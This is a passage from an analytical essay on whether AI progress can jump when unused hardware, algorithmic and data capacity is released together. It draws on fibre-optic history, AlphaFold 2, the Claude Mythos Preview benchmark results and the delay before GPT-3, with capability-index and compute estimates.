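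However, OpenAI's model did not cross the threshold for every problem at once. It produced results on only about 9% of the problems it tried, so their difficulty must vary widely, and the number of results could rise further as models improve. Some of the new results also built on others. Four other papers in the batch cite the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof about which equations a computer can solve in fractions depends on two other new results.

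If AI had passed a threshold in all work that a computer can check, progress should have jumped in other fields too. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared several fields in August, before the largest mathematical results. Reported security flaws had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 39 by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025. Higher spending on the search for flaws might explain part of the rise, and the number of flaws that attackers used had grown much less.

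Progress in making algorithms more efficient, the field that matters most for feedback, had not clearly accelerated in any of the seven public records that the study followed. These included contests to train a small language model or an image classifier as fast as possible. AI had set some of the new records, but the improvements were not unusually large. The study calls the lack of clear acceleration a puzzle, since such work is also easy to check, and notes that AI companies may be keeping their improvements secret.

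Even within mathematics, faster proofs have not made the whole job much faster. dynomight can now get some results in minutes that used to take hours, but estimates an overall productivity gain of only about 50%, because AI is still bad at other parts of the work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he had no doubt that some would lead to one once mathematicians understood their ideas.

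## Several kinds of unused capacity released together

A laboratory can have several kinds of slack at once. Suppose idle chips would give it ten times as much computing power, an untried algorithm would make that power go five times as far, and unused data or longer answering time would add another factor of four. If these gains are independent, effective compute rises by

10 × 5 × 4 = 200 times

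or 2.3 orders of magnitude. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, the releases are worth:

| Slack released | Gain in effective compute | Years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware alone | 10-fold | 1.0 |
| Algorithms alone | 5-fold | 0.7 |
| Data or answering time alone | 4-fold | 0.6 |
| All three | 200-fold | 2.3 |

A 200-fold gain sounds far larger than the separate gains, but it is worth only their sum in years, because capability usually rises with the logarithm of effective compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* expresses this as

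log(time horizon) = constant + γ × (log(training compute) + log(algorithmic efficiency))

where γ (gamma) is a fixed slope. The paper checked the rule on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same training methods. The fit was good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some levelling off at the top.

On such a scale, a joint release adds the same total capability as separate releases, but all at once. At 15 ECI points a year, the separate releases would add about 15, 10 and 9 points. Together they would add nearly 35, while the largest gain from one record-setting reasoning model to the next, up to June 2026, was 6. Very large jumps would still be hard to reach, since a jump equal to ten years of progress would need 10 billion times as much effective compute, or ten separate tenfold overhangs released together.

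### Why releases seldom coincide

Suppose developers release each of the three overhangs in full in a single quarter, chosen independently and at random from the 20 quarters of the next five years. The chance that all three fall in the same quarter is 1/20 × 1/20, or one in 400. The chance that at least two do is about one in seven. The largest pair adds up to 1.7 years.

Slower releases overlap more often, but each adds less progress between observations. If all three releases began on the same day and each took a year, they would add about seven months of extra progress in any one quarter. An instant release of the hardware slack alone would add a year's worth.

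The releases are more likely to coincide when they have a common cause. A wave of funding, for example, can pay for chips, data and researchers in the same few months. New chips can also lead to new algorithms by allowing more experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind the pretraining of two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among innovations whose experiments needed significant computing power, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. But about half of the 36 needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips, so many good ideas can be developed without a new data centre. These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at full scale, which may make algorithmic progress more dependent on hardware.

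A single insight can also make several unused inputs useful at once. Reasoning training used spare chips, longer answers and collections of checkable problems. It also needed a fairly capable model to start from, since reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts and so can't improve a model that never succeeds. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites several studies in which small models gained much less from such training, but describes the evidence as suggestive rather than conclusive. Even this insight initially advanced the frontier by only about nine months, because developers increased their use of each input in stages.

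If a design works only when all its parts are present, the different kinds of unused capacity must be released together. Fibre optics went through a change like this in the 1990s.

### Three simultaneous changes in fibre optics

Engineers rate a fibre-optic link by multiplying its bit rate by the distance a signal can travel before a station has to restore it. Laboratory records for this figure doubled about once a year between 1975 and 2000. The first generation of commercial systems needed a station roughly every 10 km. The second used a wavelength of light that glass transmits better, which increased the distance to about 50 km, and the third used the wavelength with the lowest losses. Each generation improved quickly and then levelled off.

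According to *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, most of these transitions needed a single significant change, but the one from the third generation to the fourth needed three:

- Wavelength-division multiplexing sends many signals down one fibre, each on a slightly different colour of light.
- Optical amplifiers strengthen all the colours at once, without first turning the light into electricity.
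- Dispersion compensation reverses the spreading of light pulses, which would otherwise blur into one another.

Alferness's *The Evolution of Optical Communications Networks since 1990* explains that multiplexing was an old idea. But stations at the time converted the light to an electrical signal, cleaned it up and sent it on as light. Eight colours would have needed eight sets of this equipment at every station, so it was cheaper to send faster pulses in one colour. Fibre amplifiers, which arrived in 1989, removed that cost, but they strengthen a signal without cleaning it, so noise and pulse spreading build up from one station to the next. Long links therefore also needed careful dispersion compensation. According to the March 2001 issue of *Optics & Photonics News*, multiplexing would have been impractical without optical amplifiers, and companies would probably have laid more fibres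 instead.

Installed optical fibre had unused capacity. Telephone companies ran the first multiplexed systems of the mid-1990s over standard fibre they already had in place, and got about ten times the capacity. In laboratories, the capacity of a single fibre grew 400-fold in the six years to 1996. At the older pace of one doubling a year, it would have grown 64-fold, so the burst added roughly another factor of six, or more than two and a half years of progress at that pace.

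The transition was therefore late and unusually large. It still doesn't count as a jump by the AI Impacts formula, because it only brought the records back to the old trend line. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of more than ten years in fibre performance between 1975 and 2000. The page has a warning about uncorrected errors, but AI Impacts thinks these errors probably don't affect that conclusion.

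Companies could not profitably use the spare capacity until all three parts were ready, and even then they used it in stages. They started with eight colours, then went to 16 and 32 as amplifiers and other components improved.

### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, can look like a similar case. Since 1994, research groups have tested such programs in CASP, a contest held every two years on proteins whose shapes are not yet public. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy improved slowly until 2016, and programs still failed on difficult proteins. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.88 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

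*Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* traces AlphaFold 2's breakthrough to three ingredients. The first was attention, the main technique in the Transformer. The second was a way to use huge databases of genetic sequences to find which parts of a protein touch, since two positions that tend to mutate together are probably in contact. The third was a growing stock of protein structures that laboratories had measured. All three existed before AlphaFold 2, and other groups could have combined them.

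DeepMind's program combined known parts, but DeepMind also had to invent new ones. *Protein Structure Prediction until CASP15* (2022) traces both main blocks of the program partly to earlier work, but singles out two inventions. These are a form of attention that gives the same result however the protein is turned or moved in space, and a new way of scoring errors during training.

Incomplete versions of AlphaFold 2 were useful, whereas multiplexing without amplifiers was not worth selling. The first AlphaFold improved accuracy on the hardest proteins by more than 20% in 2018, according to *Structural Models for Roseolovirus U20 And U21*. After the 2020 contest, another group built RoseTTAFold, taking much of its method from a single diagram that DeepMind had released. *A Survey of Deep Learning Methods in Protein Bioinformatics* (2025) reports that RoseTTAFold scored an average of 80 on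 the contest's proteins, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and used far less computing power.

AlphaFold 2's advance looks more sudden than it was because the contests were two years apart. It is good evidence that one strong team can quickly release several kinds of unused capacity, though it does little to show that a design can bring no improvement until it is complete.

### Gains that overlap

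The 200-fold figure is based on the assumption that each improvement helps equally whether or not the others are in place. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this on small language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They replaced one component of a modern Transformer at a time with an older version and measured how much more computing power the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Multiplying the results suggested that four improvements made since 2017 had together produced a 3.55-fold saving, but replacing all four at once showed a saving of only 1.33-fold. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate results implied a 21.7-fold advantage, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Another way of reading the training curves gave 2.7-fold for the four improvements and 5.9-fold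 for the LSTM comparison, both still below the products.

Their explanation is that parts of a design are adapted to one another. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping the engine alone would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

The gains from better data and better algorithms seem to overlap to a similar degree. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of publicly known methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If those savings multiplied, the total would be 44-fold, but the paper's joint estimate of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over six years. Measured in orders of magnitude, that is about 70% of the expected gain, close to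 the 67% implied by the LSTM comparison. Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because a model that simply added a data effect to a model effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores. That test used a single training budget and one run per combination, and it does not show that the savings in computing power multiply.

Gains also overlap when two improvements solve the same problem. In the 1980s, engineers were developing more sensitive receivers so that light could travel further between stations. Once amplifiers extended that distance, companies put the receivers aside. Engineers returned to them after 2000, mainly to fit more data into each colour of light.

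### Data gains counted as algorithmic gains

The way people measure progress can also create overlap. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress from the fall in computing power needed to reach a given capability. Better training data also reduces the computing power needed, so these estimates can count gains from data as algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data matters far more than most of the true algorithmic improvements of recent years.

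Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds this plausible. Its best guess is that software, meaning algorithms and data together, improves about tenfold a year. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be nearly a million times as efficient, although the two models' designs are not very different.

The figures from Patel and Han also support this, but only for small models and fairly easy tests. They may also understate the contribution of algorithms. Much of the work on model design went into keeping huge training runs stable, and that work saves no compute on a small run but lets developers use more chips.

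A forecaster who infers the fivefold algorithmic slack from past trends has therefore probably already included the fourfold data slack. Counting it again would give 200-fold when the right figure might be 50-fold.

### Gains that depend on scale

An algorithm can also be worth more on more hardware, which makes the joint gain larger than the product. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted both to the rule

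avoidable error = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and A is a constant. The exponent α (alpha) was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so the Transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. Solving for the compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer shows that the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the advantage about 2.4 times as large.

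This could explain why algorithms seem to have improved so quickly. An earlier study estimated that they became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain. The same improvements came to 3,360-fold when extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023. The move to Transformers and a better division of compute between model size and training data accounted for 88% of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

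The extrapolation is long, since the 2023 budgets were more than 10,000 times larger than those of the experiments. Varying the gap between the two exponents by 25% gives a total anywhere from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. Still, other evidence also suggests that scale matters. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each piece of text, but Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, both growing with compute.

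Some data improvements instead help less at larger scale. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) trained image models on a fixed pool of 128 million examples. Keeping only the top 10–20% of the pool worked best when computing power was limited. With more computing power, the model repeated those examples so often that they taught it less, and a larger, lower-quality set worked better. According to Forethought's summary, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that with enough computing power it is best not to filter at all.

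Applied to the original example, these interactions give:

| How the gains interact | Joint gain | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 200-fold | 2.3 |
| The algorithm gains from extra hardware as the Transformer did | 490-fold | 2.7 |
| The data gain halves on ten times the hardware | 100-fold | 2.0 |
| Algorithms and data keep 70% of their combined gain, in orders of magnitude | 80-fold | 1.9 |
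| The algorithm estimate already includes the data | 50-fold | 1.7 |

None of these alters the result by more than about seven months. Scale dependence matters more if an algorithm stays undiscovered for years while hardware grows. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage of modern Transformers over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year as leading developers' budgets grow. If nobody had invented the Transformer, its slack would have grown at that rate, or about 130-fold in a decade, on top of any slack in the hardware.

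Forethought doubts that such an idea could stay hidden for so long. By 2026, even a badly built Transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so researchers could hardly miss it. This argument assumes that they would try the idea on a large model. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an algorithm that works well at scale may look unimpressive or even harm performance in a small experiment. A laboratory that screens its ideas on small models could therefore reject one repeatedly, and nobody would see its value until someone paid for a large training run.

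## Large training runs and model generations

Ideas that help only at large scale have to wait for a large training run, and a developer can afford few of those. Each one needs a data centre with enough chips, which takes a year or more to plan and build. The run then occupies many of those chips for months, and the company has no new product until it ends. Meanwhile, researchers keep finding improvements, many of which go into the next run together. The public therefore sees capability rise in steps even when research progress is steady.

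If progress is g points a year and a developer releases a model every T years, then

size of each step = g × T

If N equally good developers take turns at even intervals, the best available model improves by

size of each frontier step = g × T ÷ N

With g = 15 points on the ECI and one release a year, a single developer would produce steps of 15 points, three-quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Five developers would make the same yearly progress but move the frontier by 3 points every ten weeks.

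Real developers don't space their releases evenly. If each of the five released its yearly model in a random month, the longest gap between releases would average five and a half months, and the model released after that gap would add nearly 7 points. If all five released in the same month, perhaps because all were waiting for the same new chip, the frontier would jump 15 points at once, as it would with only one developer.

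Some developers are also better than others. Suppose one of the five is always 5 points ahead of the rest. After it releases a model, the next rival to release sets no record, and the three after that raise the record by 1, 3 and 3 points. The leader's next model then raises it by 8. Steady progress can therefore produce an 8-point step when the strongest developer releases a model.

### How long to train and when to start

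A training run mostly keeps the chips and the design it started with. A very long run therefore finishes with outdated methods, while a very short one uses the latest methods but little computing power. If a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date and trains for L years before it, then

effective compute of the run is proportional to L × e^(−rL)

where r is the rate at which the developer's resources improve, expressed as continuous growth. This is greatest when L = 1/r. Redwood Research's estimates of yearly growth give these answers:

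| What improves while the developer waits | Yearly improvement | Best length of run |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.35-fold | 40 months |
| Algorithms | 4.5-fold | 8 months |
| Both | 6.1-fold | 7 months |
| Both, with a growing budget | 16-fold | 4 months |

A training run half as long as the best one achieves 82% of its effective compute. If a 16-fold increase in effective compute adds 15 ECI points, the shorter run's model scores about 1 point lower. A developer with enough chips can therefore release models more often with little loss in capability.

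Developers can sometimes finish a training run sooner by waiting for better chips. A run that takes ten months on today's chips would take five on chips twice as fast, so waiting saves time if the new chips arrive in less than five months. Large data centres also give developers a reason to wait, because much of the new computing power becomes available when a site opens. Some developers also save up for a larger run because they expect certain methods to work well only at that size.

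### What makes the steps smaller

Developers usually know roughly what an expensive run will produce before they start it, because they first train a series of small models and fit a scaling law, a curve that relates error to computing power. For example, suppose test runs at a thousandth and a hundredth of the full budget have avoidable errors of 1.00 and 0.81. If each further tenfold increase also cuts the error by 19%, the full run should reach 0.53. This forecast makes the step less surprising inside the company. It is less useful for predicting what the model will be able to do, since a smooth fall in error can suddenly make long tasks possible.

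The public sees smaller steps when companies release intermediate versions. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so anyone who went straight from one to the other saw a 24-point change. Between those releases, seven other OpenAI models each set a new company best. The largest step was 7.5 points, to o1-mini, and the last, from o3-pro to GPT-5, was just over 1 point.

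Further training of an existing model also raises capability between large runs. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, scores rose nearly 8 points from o1 to GPT-5 without a new pretraining run.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview seemed to break the trend. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to the model, but did not release it to the public because it was skilled at breaking into software.

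In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic introduced a test for acceleration. It compares how fast scores rose before and after a given model on the company's own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 AI models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Scores rose 29 points a year after Claude Opus 4.5, 1.86 times the earlier rate, and 67 points a year after Opus 4.6, 4.28 times the earlier rate. The higher ratio is less reliable because it rests on the 61 days between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

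The distance from the old trend is a better measure. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a statement by Anthropic that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend line that rises 13.6 points a year, which means it arrived about five months early. The article gets the figure in its title by multiplying two months by 4.28. Its own reading of Anthropic's chart shows a rise from about 153 to 161, or six months of progress in two. That puts the model about four months ahead, close to the estimate from the trend line.

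Even the five-month figure is uncertain. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview to reveal much about how good it was. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could raise or lower the score. It later reported a 95% interval of about 4 points either way for the score of a similar model, Claude Mythos 5.

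Mythos Preview also looks less unusual beside other companies' models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites outside estimates that put it at about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, which would be on trend for the whole industry. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 166 in September 2026 and rises about 14 points a year, so it would have been near 160 in April and near 157 in February. Opus 4.6 scored 155 in February, so some of Anthropic's sudden progress was catching up with the industry trend.

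Those estimates only convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, so they are not independent evidence. Better evidence came in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its new model class with added safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the release came less than three months after the company had judged existing safeguards insufficient. ProPakistani reports that Fable 5 scored 161 on Epoch AI's index, one point more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. This was a new record, but the increase was smaller than usual.

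### A larger step in cybersecurity

The evidence for a jump is stronger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a known flaw. It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search. In curl, a widely used data-transfer program that earlier AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

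Epoch AI also has scores for a version of Mythos Preview from before its training was finished. That version was about as good as GPT-5.5 at these tasks, and the April version was much better. So there was an intermediate stage, but most outsiders never got to use it.

Tests of later models show that success at writing exploits can rise steeply. In one, a model receives crashes from an old version of Firefox and must turn them into working exploits. Anthropic reports success rates of 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 52.4% for Opus 5 and 88.4% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had almost the same score on the company's general index. Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity, so much of its improvement over Opus 4.8 probably came from better general ability.

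However, the skill may be narrower than the Firefox test suggests. When Anthropic ran the test on Mythos Preview, nearly every success used the same two flaws. After Anthropic removed those flaws, the model still did better than its predecessors.

### The models that followed

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. In the statement quoted under *Over eight months of progress in two*, the company puts Opus 4.7 only 1 point above the old trend line, well within the margin of error. Opus 4.8, which followed on 28 May, was also on the old trend, and Anthropic (2026) found that it was no more capable than Mythos Preview.

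These two models are limited evidence against a lasting acceleration, because neither was the company's strongest. Later models in the Mythos class provide a better test. Starting from a score of 161 in April, the possible explanations predict very different scores four months later:

| What Mythos Preview was | Predicted score four months later |
|---|---|
| A temporary lead over the old trend | 160 |
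| A lasting step, followed by progress at the old rate | 166 |
| The start of a slope of 29 points a year | 171 |
| The start of a slope of 67 points a year | 183 |

Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3 in June. Mythos 5.1, released after Anthropic's August risk report, scored 162.0, with a 95% interval of 158.2 to 169.0. Both steeper slopes predict scores above that interval. Anthropic still places Mythos 5.1 above the historical line, on roughly the same path as the models since Mythos Preview, and sees no further acceleration.

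This comparison has some weaknesses. The April score comes from a chart, Anthropic recalculates all its scores whenever it adds models, and the company had at least two other models that it didn't plan to release. But for even the gentler of the two slopes to hold, these weaknesses would have to be masking a 9-point gain.

Mythos Preview was a large step for Anthropic but not the start of much faster progress, and its general capability was a normal step for the industry. Its skill at writing exploits comes closest to a jump, although seven months of progress is far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires to count something as one.

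Epoch AI's index continued to rise in small steps. After Fable 5's score of 161, Lee gives 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that by late October Google's Gemini 4 Argon had also reached 166, tying with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's score had therefore risen by 2 points without any new release, probably because Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in. That change is as large as a typical step between records.

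Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*). Hong reports that Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then took the top two places. With three companies this close together, each new model gains only a small lead.

Which model leads also depends on the subject. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. If only one or two companies are strong in a field, N is smaller and the steps are larger in that field, even when the general index moves smoothly.

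### Human research or a larger model

Anthropic says the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview came from human research. It interviewed the people responsible, who said the AI models of the time hadn't helped them significantly. The company has kept the details secret, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation.

Evidence on productivity makes it plausible. Todd reports that in February, the median estimate among Anthropic's researchers was that Opus 4.6 had doubled their output. But progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic calculated that the fourfold gain its staff reported with Mythos Preview would less than double the pace of progress, and that doubling it would take a gain roughly ten times as large. If progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' output, this implies that a fourfold gain speeds it up by only about 30%. *Over eight months of progress in two* cites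 Greenblatt's estimate of 75%. Neither speedup is close to the ratio of 4.28, and Mythos Preview could not have sped up its own development before it existed.

The main rival explanation is a larger pretraining run. Greenblatt suspected Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining, and guessed that the run took about 10^27 calculations. Todd noted that Mythos cost customers about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large.

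A run of that size could account for the step. If 16 times as much effective compute produces a year of progress, a model that arrives five months early would need about three times as much effective compute as the trend would have provided. A model five times as large needs at least five times as much computing power to train on the same data. But training compute normally grows about 3.5-fold a year, so if Anthropic's last comparable increase had been a year earlier, the trend would account for most of the fivefold increase. *Over eight months of progress in two* points out that 10^27 calculations is about on the industry's long-term trend, though it may have been a larger increase than usual for Anthropic.

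Both explanations could be right. Researchers may have found a better method that Anthropic first used at full scale in a larger model. That would explain why Opus 4.7, a cheaper model, stayed on the old trend while Mythos Preview was well above it. The gains later reached cheaper models too. Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on the general index, and Fable 5.2 was cheaper and faster than Fable 5.1 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

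An unusually large run also tends to be followed by slower progress. As Todd explains, it brings forward capability that would otherwise have come later, and the developer can't keep increasing the size of its runs at the same rate. If a model arrives five months early, the old trend takes about five months to catch up. Scores on Anthropic's index were nearly flat between April and late summer, which fits this pattern, although an easier set of benchmarks could also have made real progress look flat.

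## Delays in recognising what unused capacity is worth

The recognition lag is the time between slack becoming usable and developers or investors acting on its value. Someone has to have the idea for a large training run, and a demonstration has to convince the people who control a budget that it will be worth the money. They then approve the spending and obtain chips, and engineers train the system. Slack can keep growing throughout the lag.

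### Why Google did not build GPT-3

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. OpenAI used it for GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019. In May 2020 it announced GPT-3, which had 117 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-2. Three years passed between the transformer's publication and a demonstration large enough to show its value.

A shortage of computing power does not explain the delay. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* notes that GPT-3 used only about twice the computing power that OpenAI estimated for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google's DeepMind laboratory built in 2017. The computing for GPT-3 cost about $5 million, which Google could have afforded that same year, when its researchers invented the transformer.

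In Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), Google co-founder Sergey Brin says that the company "for sure messed up" after the transformer paper. He says it didn't take the idea seriously enough or invest in scaling it up, and was too scared to release chatbots because they "say dumb things". By then Google had been designing its own AI chips for years and owned some of the world's largest data centres.

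In 2020, Gwern thought Google's two AI laboratories had different reasons for holding back. Google Brain preferred work it could soon use in products such as Google Translate. DeepMind expected to build general intelligence piece by piece, guided by neuroscience, and paid for very large runs only when a design had already solved a hard problem. OpenAI had far less money and fewer staff than DeepMind and little hope of winning by the same methods, so it risked little by betting that a simple design would keep improving with size. Ilya Sutskever, who left Google to help found OpenAI, said that the ideas for deep learning had all existed, but that besides data and computing power, people had lacked the conviction that these would work together.

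Google's caution looks worse now than it did then. Gwern had expected the gains from size to fade at around 100 billion parameters, and was surprised when GPT-3 reached 175 billion with no sign of them fading. He knew of nobody who had made a numerical prediction of its abilities. A company would also waste a lot of money if it funded every idea that had a few enthusiastic supporters.

The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted such a lag in 1998. He expected supercomputers to become powerful enough for major advances in AI long before AI researchers could use them, because their owners would reserve them for more prestigious work such as physics simulations. AI would have to wait until machines that cost about $1,000 were fast enough. AlexNet fits this prediction well, since a graduate student trained it in 2012 on two gaming cards that listed for about $500 each.

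### A forecast of projects 100 times larger

Andy Jones argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (July 2020) that GPT-3 would end the delay abruptly. Jones considered it the first AI system with obvious and immediate economic value, and expected executives to stop treating language models as speculative research and start asking how soon they would make a profit.

GPT-3 had cost $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment, so any of them could easily afford to put $1 billion into a model 100 times larger. Investors were already giving $2 billion at a time to the self-driving car company Waymo, which was further from making money. Jones also thought the $5 million figure reflected inflated chip prices and understated what the chips could do, so computing might be more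 than ten times cheaper.

He then went through what could get in the way:

- **The gains from scale might stop.** OpenAI's own analysis suggested that its scaling law would break down at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times what GPT-3 had used. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10^15 calculations a second.)
- **Text might run out.** A model 1,000 times larger would need about 10 trillion words or pieces of words, but the world's 130 million books alone contain more than that.
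- **Chips are hard to connect.** Linking 500,000 of them is a different problem from linking 500, and testing solutions might take longer than a few months.
- **Chips might be scarce.** GPT-3 needed about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so several projects 100 times larger could use up the supply.
- **Profits might be small.** Nobody can patent a trained model, so competition could push prices down. Jones doubted that this would matter while there was so much human work to replace.
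- **Answers might cost too much.** Even at 1,000 times the size, he estimated only about $2 a page.

Jones concluded that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months". If a model 1,000 times larger then outperformed people at a wide range of work, investment would keep growing until the largest models took a substantial share of world output. Otherwise, progress would probably slow.

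By his own estimate, a single project 100 times larger would have needed everything Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter, so a timeline of months looked optimistic. Only a company that already owned a huge stock of chips, as Google did, could have moved that fast.

### What happened next

By late October 2020, 152 days after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Gwern could find no model that came near it. In January 2021 Google published a model with many more parameters, but it used only a small fraction of them for each word, so it took less computing power than its size suggests.

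Training compute is a better measure. Training an ordinary model takes about six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. This rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 calculations for GPT-3, almost exactly the usual figure. OpenAI has kept GPT-4's size secret, so the comparison uses the estimate of 2 × 10^25.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
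|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.6 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.9 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 8 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | secret | secret | about 64 |

Developers responded by catching up quickly. Compute grew 64-fold in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or a little over fourfold a year, and developers other than OpenAI published intermediate models. At the 3.5-fold yearly growth that Redwood Research estimates, compute would have grown 35-fold, so GPT-4 was about six months ahead of that trend. Jones had cited a much steeper trend, with compute doubling every three and a half months. At that rate, GPT-4 would have needed more than 800 times GPT-3's compute.

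Nine months after publishing the post, Jones called it "shrill". He still believed that companies could afford vastly larger projects, but persuading them to pay had been much harder than he expected. He had also mistaken his own reaction to GPT-3 for a typical one. He had dropped everything to work on AI safety, and knew of nobody else who had done the same.

He was right that there was unused capacity. GPT-4 used about 230,000 petaflop/s-days, 23 times the level at which the scaling law was supposed to fail, and it was a commercial success. But he wrongly assumed that companies would quickly agree to the project because they could afford it and would profit from it.

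### How long each stage takes

These cases give rough times for most of the stages:

| Stage | Time it has taken | What more money can do |
|---|---|---|
| Having the idea | Unknown, because nobody can date the moment an idea became possible | Pay for more researchers, though they may all search in the same place |
| Demonstrating it at scale | Three years from the transformer to GPT-3 | A great deal, since GPT-3 cost so little |
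| Convincing others and approving a budget | Months at DeepMind and up to two years at Google Brain | Very little |
| Obtaining chips | No time if the developer owns them, a year or more for a new data centre | Outbid other users for existing chips |
| Training | Several months | Shorten the run with more chips, up to a point |
| Releasing a product | About two years from LaMDA to Google's first public chatbot | Very little |

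The figures for DeepMind and Google Brain are the least certain. They rest on a 2022 comment under Jones's post, in which Gwern wrote that both had moved enormously towards scaling, DeepMind sooner. Outsiders seldom know when a lab decided to build a model, even if they know when it was published.

By 2022, Gwern thought that Google's main problem was turning its research into products. LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, is an example. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, helped build LaMDA in 2021. Fortune (2026) reports that he left Google in frustration because it was slow to commercialise the chatbot.

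Money helps most with the demonstration, and a successful demonstration makes later work easier for everyone. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Gwern quotes, wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it. Wiener thought the most important secret about the atomic bomb was that it was possible.

### Abilities that nobody had asked for

A finished model can also have unused capacity, if it can do something that nobody has yet worked out how to make it do. Developers then need no new chips or training run to start using that ability.

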